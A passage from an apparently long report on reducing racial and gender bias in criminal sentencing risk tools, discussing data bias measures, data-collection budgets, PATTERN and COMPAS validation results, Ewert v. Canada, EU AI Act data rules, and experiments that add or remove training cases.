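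### Measuring representation, label bias and proxies

Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, a set of three measures that a developer can calculate from the dataset itself. They offer it as a prototype for describing a dataset's problems and choosing a remedy.

The Representation Difference is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. Counting only Black and white defendants, the Broward file is 40% white and 60% Black, so the difference is −0.20. The developer still has to compare these shares with those of the population that the court will sentence.

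The Separation Difference is meant to detect label bias. It relies on a measure called AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random person with the better outcome above a random person with the worse one. In a sentencing tool, the better outcome is no rearrest. The Separation Difference is the average of two comparisons:

- **Across groups:** how often the model ranks a white person who was not rearrested as safer than a Black person who was, minus how often it ranks a Black person who was not rearrested as safer than a white person who was.
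- **Within groups:** the AUC among white people minus the AUC among Black people.

A high value suggests that the labels are worse for Black people. When Ceccon and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels in their datasets, the measure rose in nearly all of them, but it barely rose on the COMPAS data. A low value therefore gives a court only weak evidence that the labels are sound. A high value is also ambiguous because the groups may really differ, and Ceccon and colleagues concede that the data alone may not show which explanation is right.

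The third measure, sAUC, shows how well the other variables predict a person's group. The developer trains a second model to predict race from the tool's variables and calculates its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The sAUC was 0.69 for race in the COMPAS data and 0.93 for gender in the income data. Strong proxies, or variables that closely track group membership, make label bias more harmful because the tool can learn to treat the groups differently even without a variable for race. Removing a proxy can help when proxies are strong, but it does little when they are weak.

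The profile has no thresholds for when a value is too high, so for now it is more useful for comparing datasets than for approving one.

### Dividing a budget between groups

If the curves call for more cases, the developer has to decide how many to collect from each group. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, derived a rule for dividing a fixed number of cases so that the average error across the population is as low as possible. They assume that each group's error follows a learning curve like the one above, with an extra term for what the model learns from the total number of cases. Group g's best share of the data is then proportional to

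(γα)^(1/(β+1))

where γ is the group's share of the population and α comes from its own curve. At the best division, one more case reduces the average error by the same amount whichever group it comes from. That reduction is about βγα / n^(β+1), and setting it equal across groups gives the rule. The floor δ does not appear, so a group gets no extra cases just because its outcomes are hard to predict.

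Suppose group B makes up 10% of the population and both groups have the same α, with β at 0.5. Under the rule, about 19% of the data should come from B, nearly twice its share of the population. If the developer already has 10,000 cases from A and 400 from B and can collect 2,000 more, about 1,930 of the new cases should come from B. If B's error has a floor of 0.20, adding those cases would lower it from 0.25 to 0.22. A random sample of the population would add only 200 cases from B and lower its error to 0.24.

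The rule assumes that β is the same in every group, which was often untrue when Rolf and colleagues fitted curves to real data. They also tried a version that minimizes the error of whichever group is worse off, using a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres. On average, it did better for the worse-off genre than equal or population shares, without raising the overall error. But its recommendations were unstable across ten pilot samples. The recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000.

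Some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained image and text models on datasets of a fixed size while varying one group's share from zero to 100%. A model for reading chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether they made up none or all of its training data. The difference between a model's internal representations of the two groups before retraining was a better predictor of whether a group would benefit than the group's scarcity in the original data or its low accuracy, neither of which was reliable. A scale with seven factors has no comparable internal representation, so its developer would have to test the effect directly by varying the groups' shares in the existing data.

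The subgroups don't need equal shares of the data either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model with four subgroups. Equal shares gave an average accuracy of 0.921, and a tenth of all the divisions they tried reached at least 0.918. They also derived a way to calculate which subgroup to add data to next without training a series of pilot models. They tested this method on artificial, image and text data, so its value for court records is unknown. Because the pilot estimates varied so much, the developer of a sentencing tool would do better to collect a first batch of data, refit the curves and then decide how to spend the rest of the budget.

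## Collecting more representative data on defendants

Before collecting cases, the developer has to decide whom the data should represent, which depends on the decision the data will inform. A file of released prisoners may work well for a parole board but would work badly for a sentencing judge, because it leaves out everyone who got probation.

### Matching the file to the people the tool will score

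The federal prison system's risk tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), affects release rather than sentencing. It places prisoners in four risk levels, and those in the lower two can earn five extra days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of programs they complete. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to check the tool every year. The fourth check, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), covers people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019.

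The evaluators dropped 2,424 of the 42,717 people they started with. Most were prisoners admitted before September 2006, whose first classification used an older form that lacked items PATTERN needs. These prisoners had all served at least twelve years, so the results provide little evidence about people with very long sentences. The law also bars many prisoners from earning the extra credits. When the evaluators repeated the analysis on the 57% of men and 88% of women who were eligible, the men's general score ranked people about as well as before, but the AUC of the men's violence score fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75.

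Once the target population is clear, the developer compares it with the training file on combinations of characteristics as well as single ones. A file could contain the right share of Black men and the right share of older men and still have almost no older Black men. Age differed by race in the 2019 releases, where 29% of white men were over 50, compared with 12% of Black men. Defendants can also change over time. Pennsylvania built its scale on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006, so a court using it now should check whether its defendants are similar to them in age, offense and record.

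### Linking records and choosing new cases

The data a sentencing tool needs is usually spread across several organizations. Courts keep charges, convictions and sentences, prisons keep release dates and conduct records, and police or a state repository keep arrests. Probation departments often hold the interview answers, and the vendor of a commercial tool may hold the norm group and the weights. The developer has to match these records for each person, using a fingerprint-based number if the agencies share one and names and birth dates otherwise.

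Errors in matching defendants to their arrest records can make two groups' rearrest rates look different when they are the same. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups are rearrested, but the developer fails to find the new arrest for 4% of the rearrested people in one group and 12% in the other, perhaps because clerks spell the second group's names inconsistently. The recorded rearrest rates would be 38.4% and 35.2%. ProPublica checked 400 matches across its whole Broward file, but a developer would need to check about 370 per group by hand to estimate a 4% error rate in each group to within 2 percentage points.

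A developer can oversample a small group by taking a larger share of its cases than of everyone else's. Under the budget rule described by Rolf and colleagues, a group with 10% of the population might supply 19% of the data. Rates within each group remain correct, but figures for the whole population need weights of 0.53 (0.10/0.19) for each case from the small group and 1.11 (0.90/0.81) for each of the others. If 60% of the small group and 40% of the others reoffend, the true overall rate is 42%, while the unweighted data would give 44%. The developer should also sample without regard to whether defendants reoffended, because picking extra reoffenders from one group would raise its apparent risk.

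New variables take more work to collect than new cases, because someone has to ask defendants about them. Interviewing 2,000 defendants for an hour each would take one person about a year. Officials must then record the variable the same way the developer did. For example, PATTERN gives prisoners credit for being enrolled in a high school equivalency course. Its developers counted people on the waiting list as not enrolled, but the Bureau of Prisons counts them as enrolled. The difference is worth 3 points on the women's general scale, so a woman on the waiting list can get a lower score from the Bureau than she would have gotten in the study with the same record.

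### Checking a tool on a new population

Most agencies adopt a tool that somebody else built, so the data they need most urgently are those for testing it. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada made such testing a legal duty for the Correctional Service of Canada. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, had objected to five tools that the service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service had considered his results when deciding on his security level, escorted absences and parole.

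The service had known of such concerns since 2000 but had done no research on whether these five tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for that group. Canadian law required it to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that it had broken this duty because the research was feasible, though challenging. The two dissenters thought the duty covered only factual records, such as whether a prisoner had been in a fight, and the correct recording of test scores.

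The majority did not find that the tools were biased. Ewert's own expert thought cultural bias likely but could not say whether it was trivial or serious, and the court rejected the constitutional claims partly for lack of such evidence. A lower court had required Ewert to show that the tools probably gave false results, but the Supreme Court asked only whether the prison service had taken reasonable steps to find out whether they did. This seems the right way to assign the burden, because the prison service can run a validation study and a prisoner cannot. Hill and Wolfe, two lawyers who represented an Indigenous legal organization in the case, add in their article *Ewert v. Canada* that outsiders rarely see such decisions except through a lawsuit.

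The court held that if the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to study whether, and how much, they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to stop using them for that group or change how it used them. As a remedy, the court declared that the service had broken the law. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), Ewert would still have to separately challenge any decision about him.

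Two years earlier, in *Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin faced a similar lack of evidence and chose a weaker remedy, the written caution about the missing Wisconsin study. A judge who reads that caution still can't tell whether the score is too high or too low for the defendant, or by how much, whereas the Canadian rule at least makes someone responsible for finding out.

A court can't easily rely on findings from elsewhere. Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, reviewed 56 studies of risk assessment in the American adult justice system and found that the tools vary widely between states and are often closed to public review. About 79% of the literature concluded that AI and machine learning can or do contribute to bias, but the evidence relies heavily on a few real-world datasets, especially the one from Broward County.

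A tool can fail in a new place in two ways, and one is much cheaper to fix. Sometimes it still ranks people correctly but its probabilities are wrong because the local base rate is different. If reoffenders in the two places have similar records, and so do non-reoffenders, the developer can multiply each person's odds by the ratio of the base-rate odds:

new odds = old odds × [p₂/(1−p₂)] / [p₁/(1−p₁)]

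Suppose the developer built the tool where 30% of defendants reoffend, and a court uses it where 45% do. The correction multiplies each defendant's odds of reoffending by the ratio of the court's odds to the original odds, which is 0.818/0.429, or 1.91. A defendant with a 20% score has odds of 0.25, which the correction raises to 0.48, a risk of 32%. The developer can estimate the local base rate to within 5 points from about 380 cases, far fewer than a new model would need.

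The other failure is that the same variables predict offending differently in different places. Prior arrests may be a strong sign of future offending in one county and mostly a sign of heavy patrols in another. Then no single multiplier works, and the developer has to re-estimate the weights on local cases or look for other variables. To tell the two failures apart, the developer makes the adjustment, then compares predicted and actual rates at several levels of risk for every group.

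### What the PATTERN checks have found

PATTERN's developers had far more data than most. *Tailoring to a mandate* (Hamilton et al., 2022) reports that they used records of 222,970 people released between 2009 and 2015 and built four scales, for general and violent reoffending among men and among women. A current violent offense adds 5 points to a man's general score and 1 point to a woman's, while finishing high school subtracts 2 points for a man and 6 for a woman. Chen and colleagues found that separate models raised errors when each had too few cases, but PATTERN's general scales rank people by risk equally well among women and among men, with an AUC of 0.78 for both.

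The women's violence scale is weaker, only partly because of the number of women. Of 5,157 women in the 2019 releases, 285 were arrested for a violent offense within three years, and the scale had put 76% of them in the lower two risk levels. A developer planning a study should therefore consider the expected number of outcomes as well as the number of people.

The National Institute of Justice publishes full counts by race. For men on the general scale, they give the following shares who were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years:

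| Risk level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |
| Number of men | 10,869 | 14,750 | 7,514 | 1,421 | 582 |

If PATTERN were calibrated, the figures in each row would be about equal. Instead, more than half of the Native American men rated low risk were rearrested or returned to custody, with a margin of error under 5 points. PATTERN therefore underestimates their recorded risk. Ewert feared the opposite for himself, although the Canadian court had warned that an untested tool could also underestimate risk. Correcting the scores with better data would raise them for Native American men, which would be an improvement only if the arrest records fairly measure what these men did.

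The error is in the opposite direction for Black men, who were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score. Their false positive rate was 41%, compared with 19% for white men. Different base rates could explain most of a similar gap in Broward County, but here they explain less than half. If Black men had the white base rate but kept their own PPV and false negative rate, their false positive rate would still be about 31% by Chouldechova's formula. On the violence scale, Black men were instead 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offense.

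Black men are the largest group in these data, so a shortage of cases is unlikely to explain the overprediction. The National Institute of Justice reports that the overprediction dates from the first versions of the tool and has worsened for both Black men and Black women. The government rebuilt the scales after an outside review found errors in their scoring and coding, but the problem remained about as large. It also moved the cut-offs between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact. Yearly data collection has measured the problem well but has not solved it. The remaining options are to use different variables, predict a different outcome or apply a correction, though the law limits how far a correction can use race inside the score.

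For very small groups, even the measurement is doubtful. The general scale's PPV for the cohort's 96 Asian women was 91%, but this figure is based on the 11 who were rated medium or high risk, 10 of whom reoffended. Combining several years of data would help, but the number of years needed depends on the measure. To estimate a false positive rate of about 11% to within 5 points, the evaluators would need 150 non-reoffenders, or two years of releases. To estimate a PPV of about 61% to within 10 points, they would need 91 women rated medium or high risk. At 11 a year, that would take more than eight years, and arrest practices could change a good deal in that time.

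### How long a study takes

The last people in the 2019 cohort left prison in September 2019, their three-year follow-up ended in September 2022, and the results came out in August 2024. A new study of sentencing would take even longer, because follow-up for people sent to prison starts only when they are released. With a two-year prison term and three years of follow-up, the analysis could not begin for five years.

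PATTERN's evaluators avoided part of the wait by calculating scores from records that the Bureau of Prisons had already kept for classifying prisoners. Nobody in the cohort had an official score at release, because the prisons did not start using the tool until January 2020. Any agency can do the same if its old files contain the tool's variables. The main expenses are then access to the records, matching and a statistician's time. The National Institute of Justice hired two outside consultants for the work and added a third in 2023. A tool that depends on interviews is harder to test this way, since evaluators cannot go back and ask the questions.

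An agency that has to wait three years for final results could also check for serious problems after one year and limit the tool's use if it finds any. Of the men rearrested or returned to custody within three years, 61% had been by the end of the first year and 85% by the end of the second. The racial differences in prediction were similar at all three points. The Canadian prison service had 18 years between the first concerns and the judgment, enough time to complete three studies as long as PATTERN's.

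The release year also affects what the study can measure. The next PATTERN cohort, which left prison between October 2019 and September 2020, is the first in which some people had official scores and may have earned extra credits from them. But the pandemic and the unrest of summer 2020 may have changed both early releases and arrests, so a drop in rearrests could reflect any of these factors. Agencies should revalidate the tool on a fixed schedule and again after a large change in policing, sentencing law or the tool itself.

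Even a national government can struggle to obtain data on reconviction. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction to use alongside rearrest. A year later the National Institute of Justice could not say when the data would be available.

### European rules on representative data and race

The European Union will soon require representative data by law. Under Article 10 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical and other conditions of the place where people will use the system, which comes close to requiring local validation. A sentencing score would probably count as high-risk, because the list in Annex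 III includes tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending and systems that help judges apply the law.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the Annex III rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new date. The law's bans have applied since February 2025, and one of them forbids predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits.

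One reason for the delay is that European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that developers can follow to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. There is still no official definition of how representative data must be to count as "sufficiently representative". Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules don't define the practical work of managing bias at all. A developer who runs the tests in this section and states margins of error for each group would have a reasonable record to show a regulator, but no guarantee that the regulator would accept it.

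Holding data on race is a separate legal problem, because European law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, health and political opinions. But measuring an error gap between ethnic groups requires knowing who belongs to each group. The Omnibus added an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 4a*). They must record why other data would not do, and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*).

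The original Act had a narrower exception in Article 10(5). The new one also covers other AI systems and deployers, the organizations that use a system, so a court could in principle run its own test of a tool it bought. In January 2026, European data protection authorities advised that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The adopted text keeps the words "strictly necessary". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that ordinary data protection law still applies to everything outside the exception.

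The duty to delete makes repeated checks harder. PATTERN's evaluators had figures by race for each year, so they could see that overprediction was getting worse. A European agency could keep each group's totals after deleting the individual records, but it could not then test a new fairness measure on an old cohort.

In the United States, by contrast, the First Step Act requires the government to reduce any disparities in PATTERN as far as possible, which it cannot do without recording race. Pennsylvania's commission left race out of its formula, but that doesn't prevent it from keeping race in a research file.

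### The objection that data collection extends surveillance

The approaches described so far all require gathering more information about people who have already had more than their share of police attention. A linked file of arrests, prison conduct, drug treatment and addresses has obvious uses outside research. Atkinson and Casagrande describe police agencies that use statistical tools to decide where to send patrols, and a file built to make sentencing fairer could end up guiding those patrols. Oversampling adds to the burden on the smaller group. In the example above, where 10% of the population supplies 19% of the cases, each member of that group is 2.1 times as likely as anyone else to be in the file.

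The reply is strongest for records that the state already has. PATTERN's evaluators linked existing records without interviewing anybody, and their results by race revealed errors that affect thousands of prisoners. If they had refused to link the records, those prisoners would still have been in the government's files, and the errors would have remained with nobody able to measure them. Most bias corrections need the same information on race, so rejecting the data would rule them out too.

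Asking defendants new personal questions is harder to defend. A defendant awaiting sentence may not feel free to refuse a question about drugs or housing, and an honest answer could raise their risk score. Researchers could instead ask after sentencing, with consent and a binding promise that no judge, prosecutor or police officer will see the answers. The resulting data may be less representative, though, because the people with the most reason to distrust the authorities are the most likely to refuse.

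Safeguards do not answer the part of the objection that concerns biased labels. Where uneven policing has biased them, adding and better protecting data will not remove the bias, so the developer should deal with the outcome measure before paying for more cases.

### When collection is feasible

An agency can reasonably choose data collection over an immediate correction if it meets these conditions:

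- It can list everyone who will face the decision, including people sent to prison, and can observe outcomes for them or has a plan for those it cannot observe.
- The offices that hold arrests, convictions and release dates will share them, and hand checks find similar matching errors in every group.
- The smallest group of concern will produce enough people and enough reoffenders to measure the gap within a few years, while policing and sentencing law stay roughly the same.
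- A learning curve or a pilot study suggests that more cases, or a particular new variable, would reduce the gap.
- The recorded outcome is about equally accurate for each group.
- The law allows researchers to hold data on race for testing, and they can keep the file away from police, prosecutors and judges.
- There is money to repeat the check, and somebody with the authority to change or withdraw the tool if the results are bad.
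- The court can restrict the use of the score, or apply a temporary correction, until the results arrive.

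## Experiments in which data were added or removed

The 2018 experiments by Chen and colleagues showed that extra cases can narrow an error gap, but none used criminal justice data. Later studies, some using the COMPAS data from Broward County, changed who was in the training data and measured the effect. In these studies, the number of people from a disadvantaged group often had little effect on the gap, and adding data sometimes widened it.

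### Leaving a group out of the training data

Ceccon and colleagues used seven public datasets on income, employment, credit, crime rates, reoffending, chest X-rays and skin conditions. They split the income data once by gender and once by marital status, which gave eight comparisons. In each, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, left the test data unchanged and repeated the experiment ten times.

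They measured the gap in true positive rates, where "positive" usually means the better outcome for the person. In the COMPAS data, that outcome is not reoffending within two years, so the true positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly predicts will not reoffend. The gap in this rate is the same size as the gap in false positive rates when "positive" instead means reoffending.

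Removing all the Black defendants from the training data narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants from 0.17 to 0.16 with logistic regression, and from 0.18 to 0.13 with a support vector machine, another standard type of model.

Training the logistic regression only on white defendants lowered its false positive rate from 32% to 28% for Black defendants and from 15% to 12% for white defendants. White defendants in the data reoffend less often, so a model trained only on them predicts less reoffending for both groups. The average of its accuracy on reoffenders and its accuracy on non-reoffenders stayed at 67%, so it probably missed more of the people who did reoffend.

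The gap grew significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, from 0.08 to 0.21 for income by gender and from 0.01 to 0.06 for chest X-rays. In the gender comparison, the gap was still only 0.09 when a fifth of the women were kept, and it grew sharply only when all of them were removed. For income by marital status, removing unmarried people narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.29.

The paper seems to have swapped the Black and white shares of the COMPAS data. It gives the white share as 60%, but by ProPublica's counts 60% of the Black and white defendants are Black. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (2023) also treats non-white people as the majority in these data. The experiment therefore removed most of the training cases, and the model still performed about as well. This is strong evidence that a shortage of Black defendants does not cause the COMPAS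 gap. It is weaker evidence about groups that really are scarce, such as Native American defendants in most states.

The model's variables also included a risk category that COMPAS had already assigned. A model trained only on white defendants could therefore still use whatever Northpointe had learned from its own, more varied data.

### Changing the labels

Ceccon and colleagues also simulated label bias by changing labels in the disadvantaged group from the better outcome to the worse one. Changing 20% of the better-outcome labels raised the income gap by gender from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing every woman had done. Changing all of them raised it to 0.55. The same two changes raised the gap for chest X-rays from 0.01 to 0.09 and 0.48, respectively.

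The COMPAS gap did not change significantly, but the errors behind it did:

| Training data | False positive rate, Black defendants | False positive rate, white defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 15% | 0.17 |
| No Black defendants | 28% | 12% | 0.16 |
| 20% of Black non-reoffenders relabeled as reoffenders | 45% | 24% | 0.21 |
| All Black non-reoffenders relabeled as reoffenders | 93% | 78% | 0.15 |

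The model did not include race, and the other COMPAS variables are weak proxies for it, so the harsher labels given to Black defendants also raised the predicted risk of white defendants. In the last row, the gap is smaller than in the original data, but the model wrongly flags nearly everyone.

Ceccon and colleagues then compared including the group with leaving it out when 20% of its good labels were wrong. Leaving it out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, but most of the differences were well within the variation between runs. The clearest difference was for marital status, where leaving out unmarried people made the gap 0.13 smaller, but this had narrowed the gap even with correct labels.

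The paper lists COMPAS as one of the two exceptions, which conflicts with its other figures. The gap was 0.21 when 20% of the labels were changed and 0.16 when the training data included no Black defendants. Changing labels cannot affect the second figure, because there are no Black defendants' labels to change. Leaving Black defendants out should therefore have given the smaller gap for COMPAS too.

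Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers have overemphasized underrepresentation in training data, but they warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Even a developer who leaves a group out of training needs accurate records on that group for testing.

### Adding cases from the same population

In *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025) studied how the size and make-up of a training sample distort the gap. They trained models on samples of 10 to 2,000 defendants from the COMPAS data, with 30 samples of each size. The smallest samples greatly distorted the gap, and the distortion faded as the samples grew. They then fixed the sample at 1,000 people and varied the share from the disadvantaged group. The distortion was greatest when that share was below 2% or above 98%.

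In these tests, gaps in AUC or overall error were much more stable than gaps in false positive or false negative rates. *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhioua and Binkytė, 2023), an earlier version of the work, cites another study in which imbalance had little effect until it reached about 99.9% to 0.1%. These results agree with the finding that removing most of the Black defendants' cases did not widen the COMPAS gap.

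The experiments on adding cases used income data and the Dutch census, not COMPAS. For the census data, the researchers started with 100 men and 2 women and added randomly chosen women until the numbers were equal, drawing 50 samples at each size. The gap widened on every measure except AUC. It also widened when they held the number of women at 100 and added men.

The researchers attribute this to the model's use of sex as a variable. With only two women in the data, the model could learn almost nothing about how sex relates to the outcome, so it treated men and women with similar records alike. With more women, it detected the difference between the groups' outcomes and relied more on sex. The small sample had hidden a disparity that was already in the population. When the researchers altered the data so that 90% of one group and 10% of the other had the good outcome, small samples distorted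 the measured gap by up to 0.38. When the two groups had equal outcomes, the distortion was close to zero.

Adding only women with good outcomes narrowed the gap, and Zhioua and colleagues recommend balancing outcomes this way instead of just adding members of the smaller group. In a sentencing tool, that would mean adding only Black defendants who did not reoffend. If the data included 1,000 Black defendants, of whom 500 reoffended, adding 500 who did not would lower the recorded reoffending rate from 50% to 33%. A model trained on the result would tend to underestimate the group's risk, so it would make fewer false positives and miss more reoffenders. This amounts to bias correction, since the developer could get a similar effect by giving more weight to non-reoffenders already in the data.

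Zhioua and colleagues found that bias corrections also need enough data. Reweighting the cases removed most of the gap only when the training set was fairly large. GerryFairClassifier, a method that adds a fairness constraint during training, widened the gap when one group was extremely scarce. A developer correcting a model may therefore have to collect more cases first.

### Mixing data from different sources

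A county that has used all its own records has to look elsewhere for more cases. Shen and colleagues call the choice of whether to add those cases the data addition dilemma. The risk is that people with the same record have different outcomes in the new place.

Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, in *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, give a formula for such a difference. If p is the true chance that a person with a certain record reoffends, the training data show a chance of

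Δp / (Δp + 1 − p)

where Δ is the factor by which the data inflate the odds. If a file simply has too few people from a group, but those people reoffend as often as others in the group with the same record, Δ is 1 and the data have no bias of this kind. Data from another jurisdiction can have a Δ above 1 even if the group is well represented.

Suppose a court has 1,000 cases of its own and adds 4,000 from a neighboring county, where police make more arrests and the odds of rearrest are twice as high for the same record. A defendant with a true risk of 30% in the court's own county would have a recorded risk of 46% in the neighboring one. If both counties have the same mix of defendants and the model's inputs don't distinguish between the counties, the model will predict a risk of about 43%, because four-fifths of its cases come from the neighboring county.

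Ravishankar and colleagues added bias of this kind to the COMPAS training data and found that it carried over into the predictions much as their theory implied. When the bias was large enough, an automated search of unbiased test data could identify the affected group. A court that imports cases should therefore set aside some of its own cases for testing.

Shen and colleagues tested how adding data from other hospitals affects predictions of which intensive-care patients will die, using records from 12 American hospitals. Adding one hospital's data raised the AUC at a second hospital by 0.08 and lowered it at a third by 0.01. To choose between sources, the researchers trained a separate model to distinguish two hospitals' patients. The less accurately it does this, the more similar the hospitals are. The score from this model only weakly predicted how well a mortality model trained at one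 hospital would work at another, with a correlation of −0.30. Simple comparisons of the hospitals' racial make-up or death rates did not predict this significantly.

At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But adding the data from the three most similar hospitals also widened the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served patient groups from 0.198 to 0.448. At another hospital, choosing similar sources shrank that gap from 0.329 to 0.050.

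Small sample sizes may explain much of this. The hospital where the gap grew had 42 Black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would include about seven. Accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy there fell from 75% to 50%. In a group of eight, that drop would mean two more wrong predictions.

### Choosing data to help one group

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tried to find a better rule for choosing data sources. Irene Chen also led the 2018 paper that argued for collecting data first. The researchers trained each model on 1,000 patients from one of the same 12 hospitals, then added 1,000 from another. In a separate test, they added patients from only one ethnic group.

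Three measures generally did not predict how much accuracy would improve for a group of patients: the group's share of the new training data, the number of its patients added, and how similar its patients were across the hospitals. One exception was the LSTM, a type of neural network designed for sequences, for which all three measures helped predict gains for Black patients. Adding more data from the same hospital generally improved accuracy, but at one hospital it made predictions less accurate for some minority patients.

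A second dataset came from a single Boston hospital, and the researchers treated elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. Adding elective patients to the urgent-care data raised overall accuracy by 0.9 percentage points but lowered it by 1.1 points for one minority group.

The following table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst available hospital. The researchers also calibrated the finished scores with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the death rate among patients with similar scores and ensures that a higher score never means a lower risk.

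| Added hospital | Black | Black, calibrated | Other | Other, calibrated | White | White, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

The choice of hospital made a difference of more than 8 points for Black patients. But the researchers identified the best source only after seeing the results. A developer with no reliable rule for choosing should expect a gain closer to the median of 0.6 points, which is well within the margin of error. Chance also exaggerates the gap between the best and worst hospitals. At three of the hospitals, 7% of the patients were Black, or about 28 in a test set of 400, so a single changed prediction moves the accuracy for Black patients by 3.6 points.

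Tan and colleagues recommend combining good data selection with calibration and report that this improves both the best and the worst results. Their figures clearly support this only for white patients. Calibration lowered the best result for Black patients from 4.2 to 3.4 points and made the worst result worse for Black patients and those in the "other" group. One likely reason is that they fitted the calibration on only 200 patients, most of whom would have been white at nearly every hospital. A court that recalibrates a tool on a small local sample could have the same problem, so it should check the result separately for each group.

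The rule that Tan and colleagues propose instead is to add sources that bring the predicted death rate for a group closer to its actual death rate. They call the difference between these rates the mean discrepancy. It sets a limit on accuracy:

mean discrepancy ≤ 1 − accuracy

If 40% of a group reoffends and a tool predicts that 55% will, the tool must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. For minority patients, data sources that reduced the discrepancy between predicted and actual rates tended to improve accuracy. Checking whether a source reduces the discrepancy is useful, but a tool with no discrepancy can still be very inaccurate. If 40% of the group reoffends and the tool flags a different 40%, it is wrong about 80% of the group. To apply this check, the developer also has to retrain the model with each source and needs reliable outcomes for the group.

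### Why the results differ

Three of the studies used the same income data and got different results. Chen and colleagues found that the gap in false negative rates shrank as they added cases. Ceccon and colleagues found almost no change until they had removed every woman from the data. Zhioua and colleagues found that the gap widened as they added women. Zhioua and colleagues included sex as a variable in their models, while the other two teams left it out. They also used far smaller samples, too small for a model to learn the basic differences between groups.

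For sentencing tools, results from models that exclude the group variable are more relevant to race, while results from models that include it are more relevant to gender. Pennsylvania's scale, for example, leaves out race but includes gender. Because the scale uses few factors and is based on a large sample, more cases of the same kind would probably change its weights very little.

The results also depend on the measure used. A model trained only on white defendants can give everyone lower scores without changing how it ranks people. Its AUC would then stay the same, but its false positive rate would fall and its false negative rate would rise. Tan and colleagues mostly measured accuracy for each group instead of the gap between groups, and adding a new data source can improve accuracy for every group while widening that gap.

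More flexible models often depend more on having cases from each group. When Ceccon and colleagues removed all the women from the income data, the gap rose to 0.21 with logistic regression and to 0.30 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. But the random forest's gap on the COMPAS data did not grow when they removed all the Black defendants.

The remaining explanation is that the effect of adding data depends on whether the groups share the same patterns. If age and prior arrests predict rearrest in the same way for Black and white defendants, a model can learn the right weights from either group. Adding data on Black defendants then has little effect, and the gap remains because the two groups have different records and different rearrest rates. If the patterns differ, as they may for chest X-rays of men and women, the model needs cases from both groups.

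*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that the bias in COMPAS is mainly social, that the tool makes it worse, and that better sampling cannot correct it. The removal experiment supports the claim about sampling, at least for the variables in the Broward file. The researchers never added new variables, so the experiment does not rule out that doing so would help.

A developer can run the same experiment before paying for new cases. They train one model on all groups and another on all but the group of concern, then compare the two models' errors on members of that group who were left out of both training sets. If the errors are about the same, more cases from that group are unlikely to help. If the second model does much worse, the group's cases contain information that the others lack, and a learning curve can show whether more cases from the group would be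 worth the cost.

### What hospital data can show about sentencing

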